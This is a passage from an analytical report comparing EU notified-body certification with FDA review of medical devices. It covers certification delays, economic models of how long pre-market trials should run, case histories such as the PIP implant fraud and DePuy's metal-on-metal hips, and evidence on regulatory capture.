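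MedTech Europe is a trade association that wants simpler rules, so its members have a reason to stress delay. Notified bodies report somewhat shorter times. IPN's *EU Survey Highlights Certification Bottlenecks Under MDR and IVDR* summarises a Commission survey from late 2024, in which most notified bodies needed about 12 to 18 months for a new certificate. A survey by the notified bodies' own association, which also covered laboratory tests, gave a range of 13 to 18 months (Eglovitch, 2026, *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*). The association blames manufacturers for part of the delay because 65% of the files submitted under the MDR lack at least half of the required information.

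Much of the time passes outside the review itself. For large companies' technical files, the median times were about 6 months before review began, 13.7 months in review and about 4 months to issue the certificate. Half of the device makers in MedTech Europe's survey said that a notified body's challenge to their clinical evidence had seriously delayed or prevented at least one certificate, and they most often blamed unclear expectations. The assessors' fees were only 7% of the first-year cost of certification, while 90% went on the company's own staff to prepare the systems and documents.

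Too few notified bodies were available at first. Member states had designated 43 under the MDR by early 2024, compared with about 80 under the old directives in 2012. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2025) counted 51 that November, including any designated only for laboratory tests. These bodies had to recertify old devices as well as assess new ones. By the end of 2024, manufacturers had filed over 25,000 applications under the MDR, and only 44% had led to certificates, according to IPN.

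The EU has repeatedly extended the transition to the MDR, now to the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and 2028 for most others. The extensions kept existing products on sale if their makers had applied and signed contracts in 2024, but new devices still needed an MDR certificate before sale.

After an earlier shortage of capacity, notified bodies had too little work by 2025. Eglovitch reports that they cut assessment staff by 8% and subcontractors by 21% as applications fell. Training a replacement takes 12 to 18 months, so a rush of applications before the 2027 deadline could bring the queues back.

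Manufacturers say the MDR has changed where they launch new products. In a MedTech Europe survey of 138 companies, 72% of large companies preferred the EU for a device's first launch before the MDR applied, and 14% preferred the US. Afterwards, 39% preferred the EU and 44% the US. Among small and medium-sized companies, the EU's share fell from 77% to 58% and the US share rose from 13% to 23%. The shift among large companies is too big to dismiss, although these figures are stated preferences rather than counts of launches.

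### Current FDA review times

The FDA measures how long its reviews take in two ways. "FDA days" count only the time an application is under review at the agency. "Total time to decision" also includes the time the company takes to answer questions. Trunzo (2025), writing for AdvaMed, explains that the industry and the agency added total time goals with patients' access in mind.

The FDA is meeting its own review deadlines, the longest of which is 320 FDA days, or about ten and a half months, but the whole process still takes longer than the agency and the industry had agreed. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 shows that, for applications received in fiscal year 2023, the agency met 15 of the 16 review goals that applied and missed the one for total time on PMA applications. For applications received in fiscal year 2024, it had met 14 of the 15 goals already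 decided and missed the one for total time on 510(k) submissions. The FDA and companies share responsibility for the missed goals, since slow answers from companies also lengthen the total time.

The European averages run from application to certificate, so they are not comparable with FDA days. Older FDA figures in calendar time are more comparable. A technical file under the MDR takes 21.8 months on average, about as long as the 20.4 months that BCG reported for PMA reviews between 2000 and 2011, when the industry was calling the FDA too slow. The European average also covers moderate-risk devices, most of which would take the 510(k) route in the US. Gollaher and Goodall put the average for that route at 4.5 months after 2007.

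### Whether private assessors are faster

Notified bodies reviewed high-risk devices quickly under the old directives, but the files were much thinner than a PMA application, and nobody knows how long they would have needed to review one. The closest evidence comes from the MDR, which requires more than the directives did. Reviews have been slower under it, and the review phase alone takes about 14 months for large companies.

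More demanding evidence requirements may explain the long certification times, but the MDR also reduced the number of notified bodies and gave everyone unfamiliar rules. These last two explanations have weakened with time. If queues were the main problem, certification should have become much quicker by 2025, when assessors were losing their jobs for lack of work. However, certificates issued that year include applications from the busier period before it. Graeme Tunbridge of BSI, a large notified body, at first attributed the long times to people learning the new law, but later told RAPS it was disappointing that they had not continued to fall.

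For the highest-risk devices, roughly 60 to 80% of the old three-year gap arose before manufacturers applied to the FDA, and most of that time was probably spent on gathering evidence. The rest came from slower FDA review, partly because of larger files and partly because of the agency's own failings. A government that replaced a public agency with private assessors but kept the same evidence requirements should expect to save months at most and, judging by the 510(k) figures, might save no time.

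### The European reforms of 2025 and 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets time limits for notified bodies, the EU's private assessors. It applies to new agreements between manufacturers and notified bodies from 25 February 2027. Notified bodies will have 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 days to audit the quality system, 90 days to assess the product and 20 days to issue the certificate. On the usual route for high-risk devices, the audit and the product assessment run in parallel, so the limits add up to about 170 days, roughly a quarter of the current average.

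The actual time will be longer than the limits because the clock can stop. A notified body may interrupt the audit and the product assessment up to four times each while it waits for answers, and it agrees the length of each pause with the manufacturer. The clock also stops when an expert panel or another authority must give an opinion. Like FDA days, the limits mainly restrain the assessor. A notified body must not refuse a certificate merely because time has run out, so it cannot meet the deadline by rejecting difficult cases.

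The broader revision that the Commission proposed in December 2025 would speed up certification partly by reducing checks. According to *Medical devices*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, notified bodies would examine the technical file of only one representative device in each group of medium-risk products. Certificates would generally no longer expire after five years, though periodic reviews would continue. The proposal would also prioritize breakthrough devices and devices for rare conditions, and let their makers submit evidence in stages. RAPS adds that manufacturers could agree some future changes with a notified body in advance and then make them without further notice. The Commission hoped the new rules would apply by the second quarter of 2027, which looks unlikely given Parliament's timetable.

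Better data should arrive before either reform has its full effect. From 2028 every notified body must publish an annual report on how long its assessments take and what they cost. According to Azamatov and colleagues, these reports will include the median time from application to certificate and the share of work completed within the limits. Manufacturers will be able to use them to choose a quick notified body, which would reward efficient assessors but could also reward those that check less.

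## Economic models of how much testing before sale is worth

Much of the extra time before American approval went on gathering evidence, so whether the wait was worthwhile depends on what doctors and patients gained from that evidence. Economists describe the choice as a trade-off:

net benefit of testing = value of learning − cost of delay − cost of the trial

Testing is valuable because some new devices turn out worse than the ones doctors already use, and because cautious doctors avoid a good device until they have evidence for it. But it also delays patients' access to better devices, and the expense of a trial may stop some companies from entering the market. The first months of a trial usually provide the most information, while each month of delay does about as much harm as the one before, so at some point another month of testing does more harm than good.

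### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that uncertainty about a new implant costs society €100 million × V, where V is the variance of doctors' beliefs about its quality, a measure of how widely the plausible values are spread. V starts at V₀, and after T months of trial it has fallen to

V(T) = 1 / (1/V₀ + T/4)

which is the usual formula for combining an earlier belief with new data when both follow a bell curve. Each month costs €3 million in delayed access and €1 million in trial expenses. In millions of euros, the net benefit is then

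W(T) = 100 × (V₀ − V(T)) − 4T

| Months of trial | Net benefit, low uncertainty (V₀ = 0.5) | Medium (V₀ = 1) | High (V₀ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **2** | 25 | 92 |
| 6 | −3 | **36** | 126 |
| 8 | −7 | 35 | **128** |
| 12 | −18 | 27 | 123 |

The best trial lasts two months when uncertainty is low, six when it is medium and eight when it is high. The trial should stop when V falls to 0.4, because the information from another month is then worth only the €4 million that the month costs. A device whose V starts at or below 0.4 needs no trial. When delay costs more, the best trial is shorter. At €6.25 million a month, it lasts four months instead of six when uncertainty is medium.

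### Coronary stents as a test case

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) estimates these quantities for coronary stents, the mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. It uses monthly prices and purchases from 2004 to 2013 at 372 American hospitals and 416 hospitals in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom.

The two sets of rules created something close to an experiment, because the FDA generally wanted large randomised trials of stents while notified bodies accepted smaller and simpler ones.

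| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on sale in an average month | 11 | 39 |
| Stents on sale at any time, 2004–2013 | 21 | 109 |
| Share with a published trial before entry | 86% | 20% |
| Patients in those trials (median) | 1,313 | 280 |
| Total length of those trials (median) | 28 months | 19 months |

Stents that reached both markets arrived in the US 10 months later on average. For drug-eluting stents, which are coated with a drug that limits scar tissue, the average lag was 17 months. Both lags are shorter than the three years typical of new high-risk devices, perhaps because the stents were later versions of an established product.

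Comparing the EU and the US would be misleading if their rules differed because of something about stents or the demand for them. Grennan and Town argue that the reasons were historical. Congress gave the FDA its authority over devices after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured several thousand women. The EU wrote its 1993 directive after a long and frustrating effort to harmonise rules on food and drugs, and wanted to avoid duplicate government approvals.

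### How European doctors responded to American trials

The most informative comparison is within Europe. Only some of the stents on sale there were also in large American trials, whose interim results were presented at cardiology conferences. If the trials taught doctors something useful, European use of those stents should have changed differently over time from use of the rest.

In Europe, use of stents that were in American trials grew to about 2.7 times its initial level over their first two years on sale, measured relative to the share of patients who received no stent. Their use also became much steadier, as one would expect if doctors were forming a firmer opinion of each product. Use of stents outside those trials stayed about as volatile.

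The contrast is less sharp than Grennan and Town suggest. They describe average use of the second group as flat, but they estimate that it rose by about 55%. The difference in growth between the groups has a standard error more than half its size, so it is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Other checks support their interpretation. Balloon catheters for the same arteries faced similar rules in both markets, and their use showed no such pattern. The gap between strong and weak stents also narrowed from both ends, which suggests that doctors learned from the trial results. If doctors had only taken a company's willingness to pay for a trial as a sign of quality, the weakest products should have dropped out of the distribution instead. Trial results could also hurt a product. Small early studies of a stent called CoStar looked promising, but the full American trial found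 it less effective than existing stents, and its European market share collapsed.

### The demand and supply model

To put a value on this learning, Grennan and Town modelled how a doctor chooses a stent. In simplified form, the value of a stent to the doctor is

U = Q − (ρ/2)σ² − θp + ε

where Q is the stent's expected quality, σ² the uncertainty about it, p the price and ε the particular preferences of the hospital and the patient. The coefficients ρ and θ measure how much doctors dislike risk and high prices. A trial can raise U by reducing σ² even if it leaves expected quality unchanged. Uncertainty falls with T months of American-style trials according to

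σ²(T) = 1 / (1/σ_Q² + 1/σ_EU² + T/σ_c²)

Here σ_Q is the spread of quality among new stents, σ_EU is the noise in the tests required for European approval, and σ_c is the noise in one month of an American trial. This is the formula from the invented example with an extra term for European tests.

By the model's estimates, the European tests cut the standard deviation of beliefs about quality from 0.31 to 0.19, as much learning as almost 12 months of an American trial would add. Another 12 months of trial would reduce the standard deviation to 0.14, and 12 more would reduce it to 0.12. Without any testing, 12.5% of patients examined for narrowed arteries would receive a stent, compared with 24% after the European tests. Doctors learned practically nothing from ordinary use, probably because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient had received and what happened next.

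A full model of how companies decide to enter a market was too hard to compute, so Grennan and Town modeled two extreme cases. In the "more entry" case, longer trials delay every stent but don't keep any off the market. In the "less entry" case, each extra month of trials costs the company $1.6 million, and it enters only if its expected profits exceed the total cost of those months. The company also assumes that all its rivals will enter, which lowers its expected profits.

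### The best length of trial for stents

Grennan and Town then simulated ten years of the European market under longer compulsory trials. Total surplus, the benefit to patients and hospitals plus companies' profits, was highest when trials lasted 16 months beyond the European requirement in the less-entry case, a gain of 3.9%, and 17 months beyond it in the more-entry case, a gain of 6.3%.

They conclude that American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best policy. The evidence for this is good for drug-eluting stents, whose 17-month lag matches the estimate, but weaker for stents as a whole. Their average lag of 10 months is within the margin of error in the less-entry case, but below the 95% interval in the more-entry case, which would run from about 13 to 21 months. If American policy was wrong for the average stent, it probably required too little testing.

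The European gain shrinks once the model allows for what European doctors learned from American trials. Total surplus is then highest with 6 to 13 months of extra testing, which raises it by 1.0% to 2.7%, though the 1.0% gain is not statistically different from zero. Europe could keep its rules light without losing much surplus partly because the FDA's were strict. If the US had cut its requirements to the European level, European surplus would have fallen by 6.4%.

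Better surveillance after sale could have raised total surplus more than longer trials. If hospitals had learned as much from ordinary use as from a clinical trial, and at no extra cost, the best policy would have been to require no testing beyond the European minimum. Total surplus would have been 15% to 18% higher than under the best policy without such learning. For most purposes this is an upper limit, because collecting the data costs money and doctors do not assign stents at random in ordinary practice, so it is hard to tell whether a stent or the choice of patients caused a good result. But records of ordinary use can reveal rare problems that trials miss.

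### How far the stent result generalises

The result depends heavily on how uncertain quality is initially. The ranges below run from the case with less entry to the case with more entry. Consumer surplus means the benefit to patients and hospitals minus what they pay for the stent.

| Uncertainty about new stents, compared with the estimate | Best extra trial length | Gain in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
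| Half | 1–5 months | 0.1–0.2% |
| Three-quarters | 8–13 months | 2.2–3.1% |
| As estimated | 16–17 months | 5.2–6.7% |
| One-third higher | 19 months | 8.6–10.2% |
| Double | 19 months | 12.1–13.7% |

The best length of extra testing also depends, though not linearly, on how fast doctors learn from a trial. If they learned only a fifth as much each month, extra testing would hardly be worthwhile. If they learned five times as much, the best extra length would be 10 to 12 months, because they would soon know most of what they needed.

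The case for long trials weakens when new products are a large advance on existing ones. In a simulation that began with no stents on the market, the best extension to trials fell to 7 or 8 months, because patients lost more from each month of delay. Average quality in the real market hardly changed during those ten years. Most of the improvement came from greater variety, so patients waiting for a new stent usually had a good one available already.

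The best trial length is also shorter when trials cost more. At five times the assumed cost of $1.6 million a month, extra trials no longer raised total surplus in the less-entry case. The assumed cost comes from the industry survey by Makower and colleagues. If the companies that responded overstated their costs, the less-entry case understates the value of testing.

Other assumptions are harder to vary. Grennan and Town infer quality from doctors' choices, so they assume that doctors understand the evidence and act in their patients' interests. This is reasonable for heart specialists, and the inferred quality did match the rates of repeat procedures found in trials, but it would be less safe for products that generalists use. The model also assumes that companies know no more about a stent than doctors do once the European tests are over. It omits the effect of stricter rules on early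 research, and it cannot be used to estimate the value of basic safety testing, because both systems required that.

The findings therefore apply best to other high-risk devices used by a small group of specialists. On the LSE Business Review blog, Grennan and Town called the EU's new clinical requirements "a step in the right direction" for stents but urged care in drawing broader conclusions. Peltzman reached the opposite conclusion about drugs, judging in 1973 that the 1962 American rules requiring proof that drugs work had reduced welfare.

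### How a veto changes what firms test and submit

In the stent model, the regulator sets the length of the trial. But companies also choose how much to test and whether to apply, and they may know of weaknesses that the regulator cannot see. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models these choices. In the model, only the firm knows whether its product is strong or weak. It can run up to two tests, whose results are public, and can then apply for approval or withdraw. The regulator approves the product if its expected quality is above a threshold.

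An example with invented numbers illustrates the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected quality before testing is 0.30 for a strong product and 0.20 for a weak one, and the regulator requires 0.32. After one successful test, expected quality rises to 0.36 and 0.27, so only the strong product qualifies. After two successes, it rises to 0.42 and 0.33, so both qualify. But the regulator cannot tell which product it has been sent. If it approved every product with one success, the firm with the weak product would apply as soon as it had one. Unless strong products are common, the regulator therefore has to reject some applications with only one success, often enough that the firm with the weak product finds a second test or withdrawal as attractive as applying.

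Under this policy, the regulator rejects some strong products and approves some weak ones. It can deter the worst products but cannot reliably screen out those just below its standard. A veto also has much of its effect before the regulator receives an application, because some weak firms test for longer and others give up. A notified body that refuses nobody may therefore be lenient, or its applicants may know what it will accept.

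The model also predicts that more testing does not always reduce bad approvals. When testing is expensive, the regulator can infer that a firm that kept going after a failure probably has a strong product, so it approves more readily and some weak products get through. After long testing, bad approvals should therefore be more common among small firms, for which tests are relatively expensive, but after short testing they should be more common among large firms. Carpenter and Ting found consistent support for their predictions about bad approvals in FDA decisions on new drugs. Their data covered only approved drugs, so they could not test the model's predictions about wrongful rejections.

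Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study how the result changes with the reviewer's powers. In their model, a firm pays for research and profits from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the reviewer gains only if it is good. If a bad product does four times as much harm as a good one does good, a reviewer who had to decide at once would approve any product with at least an 80% chance of being good.

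If the firm can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it will stop its research as soon as the probability reaches 80%. A reviewer who can ask for more evidence will require a higher probability, since the firm pays for the research. But a firm that expects a higher threshold gives up sooner when early results are poor, and abandons some good products.

In the model, the reviewer and the firm can both gain if the reviewer commits to a fixed standard before research begins. The best such standard is lower than the one the reviewer would otherwise demand, because the firm keeps testing when it can realistically meet it. The benefit of committing early lends weight to manufacturers' complaints that the FDA changed its demands during reviews. A reviewer who also counts the cost of research may sometimes prefer to commit to a stricter standard to discourage tests of unpromising products.

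In Henry and Ottaviani's model, if research were free and delay harmless, a reviewer that committed to a standard would make no mistakes, while a firm in control would bring too many harmful products to market. When research is costly or delay matters enough, they find that leaving more control with the firm can be better for society, because the reviewer ignores the firm's costs and profits. That conclusion depends on valuing a euro of profit the same as a euro of benefit to patients, which many regulators would not accept.

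### Delay, patents and sales in two markets

Slow approval can also discourage companies from developing devices, an effect that the stent model leaves out. Andreas Peters, a German patent attorney, models one reason for this. A patent runs from the date of filing, so longer certification under the MDR leaves less time to sell the device under patent protection. The EU can extend protection for medicines to make up for time lost to review, but not for devices. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in a case brought by Boston Scientific that CE certification does not qualify a device for the medicines scheme. The US offers extensions for devices as well.

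*Regulatory Delays and Patent Term Erosion in Medical Device Innovation* (Peters, 2026) models a company that chooses its development effort over time and reuses clinical evidence and quality systems across the EU and US markets. When the company sells only in the EU, a three-year patent extension for class III devices raises its effort to develop for that market by 13.5%. When it sells in both markets, its total effort rises by 5.6%. The effect is smaller because companies plan for the world market and the US already extends patents. Longer monopolies also keep prices high, so the best extension in the model is limited in length.

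The model estimates the effect of longer patents, not of the MDR, and its percentages come from calibration, not from observing how companies responded to a change in the law. Azamatov and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite this work as evidence that research has begun to measure how regulatory delay affects innovation. The model does suggest that a government worried about lost innovation could compensate companies for the wait instead of requiring less evidence.

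### Who judges the evidence

None of these models compares a public agency with a private assessor. Only the trial length changes in the stent simulations, so the finding that Europe tested stents too little is a criticism of the evidence the directives required, not of private assessors.

The approval models contain only one reviewer, whom the firm neither chooses nor pays, but they can be extended to show how an agency and a private assessor might reach different decisions. In the earlier example, a bad product did four units of harm, a good one did one unit of good, and the reviewer required an 80% probability that the product was good. Suppose that a private assessor also gains one unit from every approval, because satisfied clients come back. It would then approve at 60%. An agency could instead be too strict. If the public blames it so heavily for bad approvals that it treats the harm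 as nine units instead of four, it will require 90% and reject products that would have helped patients on balance. Determining how large these pressures are in practice requires evidence about real agencies and assessors.

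## Case histories of devices that failed

The economic models assume that a reviewer sees honest evidence and judges it against a sensible standard. In several well-known device failures, one of those assumptions was wrong. Each failure came from a fault in one or more of the four functions of an assurance system (the standard, the evidence, the decision and the payment), and some of the worst happened under the FDA.

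### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants worldwide. Around 2000 its managers began filling some of them with industrial silicone gel, which was much cheaper than the medical gel that safety standards required. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, PIP hid the switch by keeping its purchases of industrial gel out of its records and falsifying invoices to make it look as if it had bought the expected amount of medical gel. It also used the two gels at random, so a woman could find out which she had only by having her implants removed. By the time investigators uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

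PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

The failure was in gathering evidence, since the standard already ruled out industrial gel and TÜV did not knowingly accept it. A check before sale could hardly have prevented the fraud, because the fraud began about two years after TÜV started visiting PIP. A second chance to catch it came in 2003, when the EU moved breast implants into class III and required makers to have existing models reassessed by March 2004. But a review of the design file could still miss the fraud, because the file can be correct while the factory makes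 something else.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued TÜV for €40,000, argued that it would have caught PIP if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. This is doubtful because PIP had falsified its invoices. Testing the implants would have been more likely to work. If half of them contained industrial gel (the true share is unknown), a random sample of five would have had a 97% chance of including at least one bad implant. Inspectors would have had to arrive unannounced, or PIP could have set aside good implants for them.

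The German courts rejected Schmitt's claim. The appeal court held that certification served to get products onto the market and not to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nothing had aroused suspicion. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required. The Court of Justice answered in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But they had to act with due diligence, and to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen add that the Court regarded protecting patients as one of the directive's aims, but Schmitt's right to damages still depended on German law.

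This duty was weak because an assessor that seldom inspects will seldom find evidence that obliges it to act. The MDR has since made surprise inspections compulsory. Courts disagreed about who should pay for the harm. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to French victims whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

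TÜV's dependence on PIP's fees may have discouraged it from looking harder, but the judgment does not establish that. It is also unclear whether a public agency would have caught PIP sooner. The French public regulator exposed the company only after receiving information about possible problems in 2009, nearly a decade after the fraud began.

### Metal-on-metal hips

Most artificial hips pair a metal head with a plastic socket. In metal-on-metal hips, both surfaces are a cobalt-chromium alloy, and as they wear they can release metal ions that destroy the surrounding muscle and bone. *How safe are metal-on-metal hip implants?*, Ciavarella's repost of Deborah Cohen's February 2012 investigation in the medical journal *BMJ*, reports that 13.6% of metal-on-metal total hip replacements had failed after seven years, compared with 3.3% to 4.9% of hips made from other materials. According to *Medical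 devices harm patients worldwide as governments fail on safety*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, more than half a million people received metal-on-metal hips before makers recalled or withdrew them.

Neither system required a clinical trial of these total hip replacements. When they appeared in Europe in 1997, the directives required only tests on a machine that imitates a joint's movement. The FDA considered the parts similar to ones already in use, and by the end of 2010 it had cleared 175 of the large-headed implants through the 510(k) route. Makers meanwhile enlarged the heads and shortened the part of the stem that fits inside them, a combination that increased wear. When the FDA cleared one shortened stem in 2004, it wrote that the design raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness.

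The 510(k) route allowed small differences to accumulate, because each new device only had to resemble an earlier one. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) found 95 devices in the ancestry of one problematic hip implant. Rita Redberg, a cardiologist quoted by UCSF (2013), pointed out that makers could cite a device as a precedent even after its manufacturer had recalled it.

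That hip was the ASR, made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company. Its two versions took different routes through the FDA. The ASR XL was a total replacement. The other version was for resurfacing, in which the surgeon caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. Johnson & Johnson's *Our response to the New York Times regarding the ASR hip system* gives the dates. The FDA cleared the ASR XL through 510(k) in 2005. Resurfacing was a newer technique and needed a PMA, for which DePuy applied in July 2007. In August 2009 the FDA declined to approve that version without significant additional data.

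The FDA cleared one version of DePuy's ASR hip implant without clinical trials and turned down another. Both used the same metal cup, which experts considered flawed, according to The New York Times' *Hip Device Phaseout Followed F.D.A. Data Request*. The newspaper also reported an internal e-mail in which a DePuy executive attributed the rejection to a high rate of early failure in clinical trials. British registry data later showed the cleared version failing even more often than the rejected one. DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide in 2010.

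The same agency handled two products with the same cup and stopped only the one for which it required clinical data. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions involve different operations and other parts, but it clearly suggests that the standard was the function that failed. Private assessors had no part in the American decision. A trial would probably have found the problem quickly, since researchers quoted by RAPS noted that the ASR's high failure rate was visible in Australia's joint registry after nine months.

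Officials and assessors also responded slowly once warnings appeared. In 2006 the British regulator, a public agency, set up an expert group on the hips' risks. Two of its eight members were DePuy consultants and a third worked for another manufacturer. In 2007 one of the regulator's committees decided that patients should sign a form explaining the risks. But the regulator did not alert surgeons, who went on to implant over 20,000 more large-headed hips.

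BSI, a British notified body, certified another DePuy metal hip, the Pinnacle, in 2009 and 2010. Data published since 2008 had already shown raised metal levels in some patients' blood. BSI declined to tell Cohen whether it had known of the concerns, citing its duty of confidentiality to clients. Outsiders therefore could not know whether BSI had seen the evidence when it approved the hip.

The FDA did not order makers of metal-on-metal hip implants to study metal levels in patients until May 2011, thirteen years after it began clearing implants with large heads. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) describes how those studies fell behind.

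### The fake hip

In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, tested notified bodies by submitting a file for an invented hip replacement. The journalists based the hip on a banned product said to have harmed thousands of patients, and experts helped them write the file. According to Newcastle University's summary, *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* (2013), notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave the hip provisional approval. A representative of one body said it was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and that body's fee depended on whether the application passed.

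The decision was wrong even on the file as submitted, because the design resembled one that regulators had already banned. Unlike in the PIP case, the assessor could have seen the problem without visiting a factory or uncovering a fraud. The payment terms also gave the assessor a direct financial reason to approve the device.

The approvals were provisional, so a later check might have blocked the hip implant. The journalists also chose which notified bodies to approach, and a few approvals cannot show how the others would have behaved.

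Even a few lenient assessors matter when a maker can choose among them. Suppose each notified body had a 5% chance of passing a bad file, and a maker could apply to ten of them in turn without any learning of the earlier refusals. If their decisions were independent, the maker would succeed about 40% of the time, compared with 5% under a single reviewer with the same error rate.

### Philips breathing machines and recalls in the United States

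In 2021 Philips began recalling millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and patients could inhale the particles. Many were CPAP machines, which keep the airways of people with sleep apnoea open at night. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the case without naming the company in *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). The FDA received over 500 reports of deaths associated with the machines between 2021 and their removal from the market in 2024, though such reports do not prove that the machines caused the deaths.

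Philips also won a court dispute over the recall with shareholders who alleged misleading disclosures and management failures (The Express Tribune, *Philips wins court battle over devices recall*, 2026). The dispute concerned what the company told investors, so the ruling does not settle whether the machines were safe or whether the FDA acted quickly enough.

The function most clearly in question is gathering evidence after approval, for which the FDA relies heavily on manufacturers. GAO examined 3,934 device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and found that manufacturers had identified the problem in 96% of them and the FDA in 4%. The FDA ordered none of these recalls. It has had the power to order recalls since 1990 and has used it four times, most recently in 1992. When a company recalls a device voluntarily, the FDA cannot force it to change its recall plan, for example to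 warn patients as well as doctors.

Manufacturers may find most faults first because they know their products best, and the threat of an order may persuade them to act. But in one of GAO's examples, the manufacturer of a warming blanket for patients with hypothermia did not report that some blankets had burned patients' skin, although the law required it to. An FDA inspector discovered the burns during a visit in 2023. The inspection found what the paperwork had left out, which TÜV's visits to PIP never did, but the recall did not begin until December 2024.

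GAO also found that the FDA lacked the staff to supervise recalls properly. Officials often skipped the companies' progress reports and the in-person checks that customers had acted on recall notices. The FDA aims to close a recall within three months after the maker finishes it, but 74% took longer, up from 51% in 2005–2009. The missed checks are more serious than the late closures, which are partly a paperwork problem because the maker has already reported that its work is done. Without the checks, the FDA may not know whether faulty devices are still in use. Although a public agency does not have to win clients, it depends on its budget, and a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the FDA from filling three new recall posts.

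### The FDA's 2012 case against Europe

In April 2012 the *Star Tribune* obtained an internal FDA report on 12 kinds of high-risk device that Europe had approved and the US had not, all of which the agency considered unsafe or ineffective. They included breast implants and stents for repairing aneurysms, according to TechNewsLit. According to FDAnews' *EU-Style Device Approval Poses Patient Safety Risks, FDA Says* (2012), the FDA argued that notified bodies accepted laboratory tests, literature reviews or small trials, and that such limited testing could miss serious dangers. Most of this criticizes the European standard, not private assessors.

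The FDA had an interest in the report's argument. Members of Congress and industry groups were proposing changes to FDA procedures, and the *Star Tribune* described the report as a defence of the agency's practices. William Maisel, a senior official in the FDA's device centre, said the agency was expecting questions about the data it demanded, and added, "This is the evidence" (Gaffney, 2012, *Internal FDA Report Slams European Regulation of Medical Devices as Ineffective*). The agency decided not to distribute the report widely, according to the Gray Sheet's *FDA Will Not Broadly Release Report Criticizing EU Oversight*.

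The FDA's report covered devices that Europe approved, that the US did not, and that turned out badly. It left out European devices that worked well while Americans waited for them, and failed devices that the FDA itself had allowed, such as the ASR XL. An agency choosing cases to defend itself will naturally pick those where its caution proved right. Ralph Jugo's small study of devices the FDA rejected found no reported safety problems with them in Europe.

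Critics of the FDA used the same method. *Substantially Unsafe*, published by the consumer group Public Citizen in February 2012, cited rising recalls and "tragic cases" as proof that the agency was failing to protect Americans. Both documents could be entirely accurate without showing which system was safer. Suppose one system approves 1,000 devices and 20 fail badly, while another approves 400 and 12 fail badly. The failure rates are 2% and 3%, but an opponent of either system could publish a list of 12 such failures, and readers could not calculate either rate from that list.

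Case histories are better suited to showing that a particular failure is possible and how it happens. A notified body visited PIP's factory for ten years without noticing the fraud, and a public agency cleared the ASR, a dangerous implant that nobody had tested in a trial. A legislator can act on such findings without knowing how common the failures are. *The lack of implant regulation in Europe is finally starting to bite* (Cohen, 2012) reports that a European Parliament committee responded to the breast implant and hip scandals by calling for compulsory studies of implants before sale and a single European database.

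Estimating how often assessors approve bad devices would require a different kind of study. Researchers could send the same flawed file to a random sample of notified bodies and to the FDA, and count the approvals.

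## Evidence of regulatory capture in agencies and private assessors

A representative of one notified body told undercover journalists that the body was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'. Regulatory capture means that a regulator or auditor has come to consistently serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. A single remark or bad approval cannot establish such a pattern, and neither can the fact that companies pay their assessors.

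### What capture means and what would prove it

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but economists now treat it as the source of the idea. Stigler thought companies wanted protection from new rivals even more than subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines in the US since its creation in 1938.

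Stigler's statistical test used the weight limits that every American state had set for trucks by the early 1930s. Railways wanted tight limits because trucks took their business. Stigler found that states allowed heavier four-wheeled trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where railway journeys were long, which meant trucks competed less with trains. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as a regulator trying to protect the roads would. Together the three factors explained half of the variation in limits between states. For six-wheeled trucks they explained only a quarter, and the effect of road quality was not statistically significant, although Stigler wrote that all three effects were.

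The test rightly allows for a public reason before looking for a private one. But a correlation between a rule and an industry's interests does not show that the industry obtained the rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require stronger evidence. Someone who alleges capture should state what the public interest requires, in terms that others could prove wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately acted to bring about the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest American case, does not fully meet the last requirement.

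A decision about a device is evidence of capture only if it favours the company and the legal standard does not explain it. If a notified body approved a file that did not meet the old directives' requirements, possible explanations would include capture, incompetence and overwork.

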